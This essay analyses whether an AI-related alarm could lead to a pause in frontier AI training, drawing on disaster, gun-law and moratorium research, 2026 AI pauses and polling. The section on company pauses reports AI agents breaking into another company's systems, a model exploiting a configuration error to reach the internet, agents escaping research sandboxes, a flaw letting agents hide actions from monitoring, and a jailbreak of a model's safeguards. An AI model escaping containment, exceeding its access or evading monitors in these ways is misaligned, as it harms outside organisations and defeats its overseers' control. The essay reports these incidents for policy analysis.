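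Elections give politicians another reason to favour relief over prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government disaster spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. A pause in AI development is a form of preparedness, so politicians who supported one could expect little reward from voters if the disaster never came.

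### More gun bills after mass shootings, but in which direction?

Research on mass shootings bears more directly on when alarm becomes law, because it follows bills through legislatures. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws dating from 1990 to 2014 from all fifty states. They matched these with 169 mass shootings, defined as incidents with at least four deaths, excluding gang and drug crime and most killings within families.

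For each shooting, they compared the change in the state where it happened with the change in other states over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends and lasting differences between states. It relies on shootings occurring more or less at random across states. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables they checked, only unemployment was associated with a higher chance of a shooting. When they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, they found no effect.

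Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state the following year by about 15%, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the number by about 2.3%. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths, but they estimated, without much precision, that one death in a mass shooting affected the number of bills as much as about 125 individual gun homicides.

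New bills are a weak sign of new laws. Over the whole period, states enacted roughly one gun law for every six bills introduced, so at that rate 2.4 extra bills would mean less than half an extra law. The effect on enacted laws also depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not statistically significant |
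| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not statistically significant |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, not statistically significant |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

A result that is not statistically significant could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that the shooting had no effect. Shootings with ten or more deaths were followed by more laws tightening gun rules under both parties, but they were so rare that this finding is based on only eleven observations.

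People who wanted fewer guns and people who wanted more could both cite the same shooting as evidence. After the Parkland school shooting, Florida legislators allowed teachers to carry guns, and a Republican supporter argued that this would let "the good guys" stop the bad. Gun-rights supporters were also better organised. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. This fits Birkland's view that an event's effect depends on which groups are ready to use it.

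One weakness of the study by Luca and colleagues is how it classified laws. The researchers paid people to judge from short summaries whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions, and the two readers of each law agreed only 52% of the time. Dropping disputed and neutral laws left 37% of the total, which is fewer than one law per state per year, tightening and loosening laws combined. A doubling of loosening laws may therefore mean only a few additional laws.

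News coverage may explain part of the rise in bills. An extra hour of gun stories on the networks' evening news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so Luca and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the deaths.

Voters near a mass shooting did not necessarily want the looser gun laws that Republican legislatures passed. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they occurred. He got similar results when he compared successful shootings with failed ones. A loss of that size in one county rarely threatens a state majority, so a legislature can loosen gun laws even after local voters have turned away from Republicans.

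The pattern may also change as groups organise. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that after future shootings he expected advocates of stricter gun laws to be better informed and more ready to promote specific policies than earlier campaigners had been.

An AI leak could similarly lead to many bills but no pause. Legislators who already distrusted the companies would propose limits on training. Others could take the same leaked memo as proof that America must stay ahead of China, and propose more money for research. Or they could argue that such a dangerous technology needs a single national rule, and propose preempting state laws. The comparison by which party controls the legislature can't show how an event would affect laws when one party holds Congress and the other holds the presidency, as will happen from January 2027.

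### Which events reached AI policy documents

Events can also fail to reach the people who draft policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 AI policy documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on AI.gov. They included strategies, technical reports and requests for comment, mostly from the executive branch. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs by the events, problems and solutions they mentioned.

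He found 274 mentions of focusing events. Nearly 96% concerned technical advances, contests between people and machines, adoption by industry and government, foreign and military affairs, or experts' concerns. Protests, scandals and disasters made up the rest, and only 10 of the 63 documents mentioned any of them. In those years the press reported wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but hardly any of this appeared in the documents. The documents also left out the widely reported warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

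Officials did discuss ethics in some 57 documents, but usually as one consideration among many or as a way to make the public trust and buy AI products. The problem they raised most often was how to realise AI's benefits. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 documents and ethics in 12. They mentioned public opinion as something to consider in only 13.

These documents contained many more proposals for research money, training and access to data than for restrictions on AI. In Kingdon's terms, if a scandal had broken in those years, the executive branch would have had few restrictive proposals ready. Officials looking for a ready answer might well have chosen more safety research.

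The study has several limits. Schiff did all the coding himself, so nobody else checked his judgements. His definition of a focusing event is much broader than Birkland's. Counting mentions cannot show whether an event changed a decision, and he acknowledges that scandals may have influenced the public or legislators without that influence showing in agency documents. His data end almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they show the starting point of federal policy but not how officials would respond to a leak now.

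### How AI became a partisan issue in the states

State legislators were more willing to regulate AI, at least in general terms. They introduced about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). The researchers surveyed legislators and used votes, hearings and floor debates to study four efforts that produced regulation, in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

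The survey went to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 replied. Of those, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate it. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

The four cases followed a similar pattern, in which agreement between the parties weakened as the rules became more demanding and touched on subjects that already divided them. A 2019 Idaho bill dealt with software that estimates a defendant's risk before trial. Its Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the software was free of racial bias, but opponents disputed that requirement. He dropped it and kept a rule that the public could inspect how the software worked, and the Republican-dominated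 legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, members of both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.

Colorado is the most relevant example for a pause. In 2021 its legislature voted along party lines to regulate insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations had opposed the bill or sought major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had supported it. In 2022, with some Republican votes, the legislature temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition. Six academics supported the restrictions, the police chiefs' association also wanted a pause on purchases until there were rules, and only two witnesses testified against the bill. The developers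 of facial recognition had few allies because many of its users were undecided, divided or absent. The law did not halt development of the technology. Companies that rely on advanced AI would have much more to lose from a halt to training, and would probably support the developers.

Some established companies may favour regulation because AI threatens their business. The bail industry's trade association helped draft the Idaho bill, since the risk software could reduce demand for bail. Publishers, or professions that expect to lose work, might also join a campaign for restrictions after a leak.

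Jacobson and colleagues call the choice of policy area "subsystem shopping". A sponsor can present the same technology as a matter of policing, schools or consumer rights, and legislators will bring their existing loyalties in that area. Deception by an AI system is a new problem without an obvious party position, which could help a bill win support from both parties. A claim that the same system will cause racial discrimination or mass unemployment would divide them more easily. But the researchers think cooperation has become less likely since 2022, as lobbying has become better coordinated and proposals more specific.

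Some of their evidence is thin. Fewer than 2% of the legislators they contacted answered, and none came from California or Texas. The case studies cover only measures that passed, so they can't show how often partisanship killed a bill, and they don't test the effect of a sudden event.

Later figures suggest that state activity continued to grow without a single major shock. *Regulating AI (2026)* reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, and that 31 states had set up committees to examine AI. It also cites a finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. Committees may help laws pass by developing proposals and expertise, but states that already wanted to regulate AI were probably also more likely to create them.

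### Before and after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gives researchers a clear date for comparing attitudes before and after. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. Support for regulating AI was higher in the second survey, after adjusting for party and personal characteristics, and the parties differed. The rise is consistent with ChatGPT having made officials more concerned, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of other news because they had no comparison group that had not heard of ChatGPT.

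*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, the study kept the 74 that were really about it. Three readers divided these among themselves and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or neither.

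The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Most of the additional articles about risk concerned immediate problems, such as bias or unreliable police software, while warnings about long-term danger increased less. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles. Politicians wrote 14, none of which focused on long-term risk. Computer scientists didn't write about long-term risk either, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles about it.

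Public attention to AI therefore grew without Swedish politicians taking the lead on its most serious possible dangers. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the important decisions were being made in the European Union. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, but the Commission had proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so a national newspaper debate is a poor guide to when a law will come.

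The sample is too small to support precise conclusions, and some of the published counts by type of author don't add up. Opinion pages also reflect who wants to write and whom editors accept. The researchers did not examine what politicians said in parliament, so they could have missed a politician who raised existential risk there but never wrote about it.

### From thousands of disasters to one leak

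None of these researchers studied a decision to halt an industry. An ambassador could release disaster money without asking anyone to give up a business, and many gun laws make small changes to existing rules. A pause in AI training would meet far stronger opposition, so the estimated effects on relief and gun bills can't be used to calculate the probability that Congress would pass one.

The findings about timing and direction are more useful, because an AI leak would also compete with other news and political parties would also respond according to what they already wanted. But averages from thousands of disasters or 169 shootings are a poor guide to a single leak, which might be far more alarming than any of them or be forgotten in a week.

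Researchers could study smaller AI incidents the way Luca and colleagues studied shootings, by comparing bills in the state where each incident happened with bills elsewhere. Databases already list hundreds of incidents, and states now have enough AI bills to compare. This would work for a self-driving car crash or a wrongful arrest, which mainly concerns one place, but not for a leak like the one in *AI 2027*. Legislators in all fifty states would read that story on the same day, leaving no unaffected state for comparison.

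## How long pauses have lasted after an alarm

A regulator, a group of scientists or a company can halt an activity long before a legislature votes on it. The older pauses in the table lasted between four and a half and 38 months. The AI pauses that had ended by early December 2026 lasted between eleven days and several weeks. Pauses usually ended when whoever controlled the restart decided the work was safe enough, and in most of the AI cases that was the company that wanted to do the work.

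| Pause | Start and end | Length | Who imposed it | What ended it | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 26 July 1974 – 27 February 1975 | 7 months | Scientists, voluntarily | Agreement on precautions | Federal guidelines in 1976, no statute |
| Riskier recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts | July 1976 – February 1977 | 7 months | City council | Report by a residents' panel | City ordinance |
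| Deepwater oil drilling | 28 May – 12 October 2010, with a break | 4.5 months | Interior Department | New safety rules, after a court had blocked the first order | Regulations, no statute on drilling safety |
| Research on spreading bird flu between mammals | 20 January 2012 – 23 January 2013 | 12 months | Scientists, voluntarily | Scientists' judgement that governments had had time to respond | Funding rules |
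| Federal funding of gain-of-function research | 17 October 2014 – 19 December 2017 | 38 months | White House | New review procedure | Funding rules, no statute |
| Boeing 737 MAX flights | 13 March 2019 – 18 November 2020 | 20 months | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA approval of changes | Certification law, December 2020 |
| Training AI beyond GPT-4 | Requested 22 March 2023 | Never began | Nobody | – | None directly |
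| Access to Claude Fable 5 | 12 June – 30 June 2026 | 18 days | Commerce Department | New safeguard and company promises | Voluntary commitments |
| Some OpenAI training | Summer 2026 | 2 weeks | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Company rules |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training | Summer 2026, mostly over by 31 August | Several weeks | Anthropic | New monitoring | Company rules |
| OpenAI's frontier training | 20 September – 1 October 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI | Security tests and repairs | Company rule against internet access |
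| Training of Anthropic's next model | November 2026 – January 2027, planned | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic | Still in force | – |

Some of these lengths depend on what counts as the end. The Interior Department lifted its drilling moratorium in October 2010 but approved no new well of the kind it had halted until February 2011. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the 737 MAX until January 2023. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks for one kind of training, but its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*.

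### A request that scientists followed and one that companies ignored

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff and spread. The biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed such an experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

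The pause was fairly easy to observe. The request covered a narrow set of experiments, and Berg's group promised an international meeting early the next year, so nobody was agreeing to wait indefinitely. Many American biologists also depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Berg's group had asked to draw up guidelines. Almost no biotechnology industry existed yet, so a delay could mean a lost publication for a researcher but did not deprive a company of its main income.

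About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, but these bound only researchers who received federal money. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the rules to companies, but none passed. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and newer evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared. The city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for seven months while a panel of residents studied them, then passed an ordinance that allowed them under local supervision.

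In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter making a similar request about AI. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter.

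Several things that had helped in 1974 were missing in 2023. Berg and his co-signatories included people who would otherwise have done the experiments, whereas few of the 2023 signatories ran a leading AI laboratory. Training more powerful models was the companies' main business. During the six-month pause, OpenAI's rivals could have caught up with it but not overtaken it. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, but nobody had arranged a meeting for this or had the authority to decide when training could restart.

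### When a regulator controls the restart

The Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for so long largely because Boeing, which was losing money, could not end the grounding itself. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acting on faulty sensor data pushed their noses down. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so. Boeing expected it to fly again that year, and by January 2020 estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

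The FAA had to approve new software, wiring changes and new pilot training before the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again. In December 2019 its head, Steve Dickson, told Boeing's chief executive that the company's timetable was unrealistic. A few months later, the pandemic left airlines with more planes than they could use, so waiting cost them less.

Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in December 2020, 39 days after the grounding ended, as part of the annual spending bill. The law required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who check planes on its behalf. The long grounding may have helped indirectly, since it kept the dispute going while a House committee completed an 18-month investigation. The law also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying planes without modern cockpit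 alerts. But when two new versions of the MAX were about to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them in the next must-pass spending bill.

A regulator can keep a pause in place even longer when it does little economic harm. Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make a virus more contagious or deadlier. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It said the pause would last until the government had assessed the risks and adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. The order initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH let ten continue. Virologists complained, but no large industry was losing sales.

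The pause ended when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky projects before funding them. The procedure was easy to replace because it was an administrative policy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

A pause can last much longer than planned if it is tied to a condition. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop work on making bird flu spread between mammals for 60 days, so that governments could consider the risks. The governments needed more time, and the researchers waited a year. Those in the United States had to wait longer because the government had not finished its funding rules.

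### A court blocks the drilling moratorium

A court can interrupt a pause that has broad public support, as happened with the 2010 drilling moratorium. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April, its well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling at 33 deepwater sites. Companies that supplied boats to the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the order. He found that the department had not properly explained why an accident on one rig justified stopping all the others.

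The first moratorium had lasted 25 days. Drilling mostly stayed shut down afterward because companies expected a new order and did not want to start work they might have to abandon. The department issued a second moratorium on 12 July with a longer justification. It lifted that one in October, seven weeks early, for operators that complied with new rules on well design and workplace safety. Politicians from the Gulf states had been complaining about lost jobs for months, which may also have contributed to the decision.

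The House passed a bill on offshore drilling in July 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, but the Senate never voted on it. Two years later, Congress used a transport bill to send most of the civil fines for the spill to the Gulf states. Legislators found it easier to send money than to restrict an industry, as they did again after COVID-19.

An executive order to pause AI training could face a similar lawsuit. A judge could ask why evidence about one company's system justified stopping every other company. The government would find that hard to answer after a leak like the Agent-4 memo in *AI 2027*, which concerns a single model that only OpenBrain has.

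### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has forced one advanced AI model off the market. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. In *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as a new use of export control powers.

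The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The FAA had a procedure for letting a plane fly again, but Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the suspension.

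On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, over 100 of them according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

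The technical fix may have mattered less than the promises Anthropic made alongside it. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so if its tests were right, keeping Fable 5 offline did little to stop attackers. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including giving officials earlier access to new models and setting aside computing power for government research.

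Bove suggests that the company had reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might worry about a government that could switch off its models whenever it liked. The government lost no revenue while it waited.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The suspension produced only voluntary commitments. A longer one might have ended up in court, as the drilling moratorium did, or put more pressure on Congress to write the rules.

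### When a company ends its own pause

OpenAI halted some of its work in July 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to restart, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

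OpenAI had partly committed to the pause in advance. It could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place. Some work therefore stayed on hold after the two weeks, until it met new standards for isolation and monitoring.

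OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. It began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and the company made repairs before restarting training. It also decided to train frontier models without internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages.

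OpenAI judged for itself whether these repairs were good enough, whereas the FAA could refuse to let the 737 MAX fly when Boeing said it was ready. On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

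Anthropic also paused part of its training that summer, after finding that its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed with a new monitoring system, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, before any of these incidents became public. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and allowed those back only after they were fixed. So a company can sometimes find a delay worthwhile without any public alarm, at least when it expects the work to improve its models.

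The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argued that neither company came close to what campaigners mean by a pause. Both stopped only the work they did not trust. Campaigners could reply that even a partial halt shows that a company can stop when it wants to. It does not show that a company would stop all frontier training for six months, which would cost far more.

OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Competition adds to the pressure to restart. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors.

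Despite that change, Anthropic announced a new delay on 30 November, eleven days after its stock market debut. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that setbacks in launching models had been "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

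Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, however, quotes Amodei calling a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

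### Did pauses end when attention fell?

The longest pauses outlasted the public alarm, although nobody has measured public attention in the same way for all these cases. By the time the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again, the pandemic and a presidential election had dominated the news for months. Few people outside virology were still following the gain-of-function dispute when that pause ended in December 2017. In both cases, officials had set conditions in advance for ending the pause, and it continued until they decided the conditions had been met.

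Other pauses ended while attention was still high or rising. The public argument over recombinant DNA peaked in 1976 and 1977, after scientists had ended their moratorium. Fable 5 returned within three weeks, and OpenAI restarted its frontier training within about a week of the first news reports of the pause.

The drilling moratorium fits the theory of fading attention best. News coverage fell after BP capped the well in July, and the department lifted the moratorium early. But the new safety rules were ready by then, so either fading attention or the finished rules could explain the timing.

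Attention may still affect how strict the conditions are. An agency under scrutiny has reason to demand more tests, and a company that sets its own conditions can choose easier ones when few people are watching. Outsiders had little chance to influence the company pauses of 2026 this way because they often heard about them too late. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause after most of the training had resumed. On 19 August, when that pause was probably under way, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so anyone still lobbying to extend the pause in mid-October was too late.

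## What opinion surveys show about AI alarm

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and a majority thought slowing it down would be good. Far fewer treated AI as a leading issue when deciding how to vote. Headlines about "concern" often mix up these different kinds of question.

Besides opinion and salience, pollsters can measure intensity, meaning how strongly people hold a view. A leak could change any one of these without changing the other two.

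### How many people fear extinction?

Poll results on AI danger depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the same month, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Politico poll, 63% saw at least a "moderate risk", which is close to the Reuters/Ipsos figure but includes people who called the risk only moderate. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports that 20% called the risk significant and 17% thought extinction almost certain, which leaves 26% who called it moderate.

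Roughly a third of Americans seem to think extinction is a serious prospect, and about another quarter accept that it could happen. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly agree that AI "could" get out of control, so a campaigner who quotes the 62% as the share of voters who expect a catastrophe overstates that share.

Answers to questions about competition with China depend just as much on wording. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Asked to choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important and 23% said staying ahead of other countries was. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many people seem to want both,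 which a forced choice doesn't show.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In the CBS News survey, very few wanted to stop AI completely. A six-month halt to training the largest models would fall between slowing and stopping, so neither result shows how many people would support it.

### Stronger feelings about data centres

In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Seventeen percent called it "extremely" bad, compared with 2% who called it "extremely" good. Most of those who thought AI was bad for society chose a milder answer, and respondents were evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

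Data centres arouse stronger feelings. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup poll from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near them and 48% were strongly opposed. About two-thirds of opponents were therefore strongly opposed, while fewer than a third of the people who think AI is bad for society call it extremely bad. People are less likely to agree to "extremely" than to "strongly", which may account for some of the gap.

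### Where AI ranks among other issues

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (8 October 2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the midterms. AI ranked eleventh of the 16 issues Pew asked about, just behind gun policy. The economy ranked first, at 84%.

Far fewer people name AI as a problem when they have to bring it up themselves. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In June 2026, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", and the share had not risen above 1% in the six previous surveys. In *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI after the leak. The real figure would have to rise at least fortyfold to match that. However, the category probably misses some worry about AI, because a person who expects to lose their job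 to it may answer "unemployment".

A Pew survey of 3,554 adults, including 2,779 registered voters, asked what people most wanted candidates to talk about. Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that the economy came first with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9% and immigration with 7%. AI is not among the leading topics the article lists.

Gallup also asked 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October how much each of eleven issues mattered to their vote. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* lists six of the eleven issues, and AI is not among them. If AI was one of the other five, at least 29% of the voters must have called it extremely important, because climate change ranked last at 29%.

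AI was also competing with rising prices for public attention. According to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), inflation had been the top issue in the Economist/YouGov series for four years, and in early October more people chose it than ever before. After the election, on 20–23 November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 citizens what their most important issue was, whether AI was advancing too quickly, and whether the government should regulate it more. Comparing each person's answers can show how many of those who want more regulation put another issue first.

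### The exit poll and its 56%

NBC News' exit poll at the November midterms seems to contradict these low rankings. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The combined 56% is higher than the 44% who had told Pew that AI was very important.

But voters in this kind of exit poll rate the importance of a subject the pollster has already named, so they can call data centres a major factor even if they hadn't thought about them before voting. They can also say the same about prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Before the election, Marquette pollsters in Wisconsin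 had found strong opposition to data centres, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

The question also seems to have combined AI and data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as a question about data centres, but The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports the 56% as the share influenced by "AI and data centers". A voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of rogue AI could both have answered "crucial", though they want different laws.

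The exit poll's 56% figure is flawed, but it can still have political effects. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites it to support the firm's view that concern about AI played a "seminal role" in the elections. If enough members of Congress read the poll the same way, it could change their sense of what Kingdon calls the "national mood", and they may feel pressure that few of their voters meant to apply.

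### Why majority support puts so little pressure on lawmakers

A legislator who ignores a popular demand loses little unless some voters would change their vote over it. In Pew's survey, ten other issues were each very important to more voters than AI was. Because voters have to weigh all of these issues in choosing one candidate, someone who wants AI regulated will often support a candidate who opposes regulation but shares their views on the economy or immigration.

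The pressure is also weakest among Republicans, where a Senate bill would need it most. In Pew's survey, AI was very important to 54% of people supporting Democratic candidates but only 34% of those supporting Republicans. An AP-NORC poll from 24 to 28 September shows a similar gap. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said "too fast". Among all adults, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

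People who want AI regulated disagree about who should do it. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A month later, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 63% lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. AP-NORC found that about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. Voters who doubt that Congress can regulate AI have little reason to phone a senator about it, and neither party can be confident that trying to regulate it would win votes.

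Most of these questions also don't mention what people would have to give up for a solution. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they could agree to that without giving anything up. In Downs's terms, pollsters mostly survey people in the second stage of the cycle, before they have thought about those sacrifices.

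Data centres are a contrast because voters can connect their opinion to a specific politician's decision. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby (43% "a lot"), and only 8% like such leaders. Among supporters of Republican candidates, those who dislike such leaders outnumber those who like them by three to one. A governor who approves a site can expect some nearby voters to hold it against them. A pause in training has no local site and few officials whom voters could hold responsible.

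### Before and after the events of July and September

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. To find out whether these events changed opinion, researchers need survey responses to an identically worded question from before and after them.

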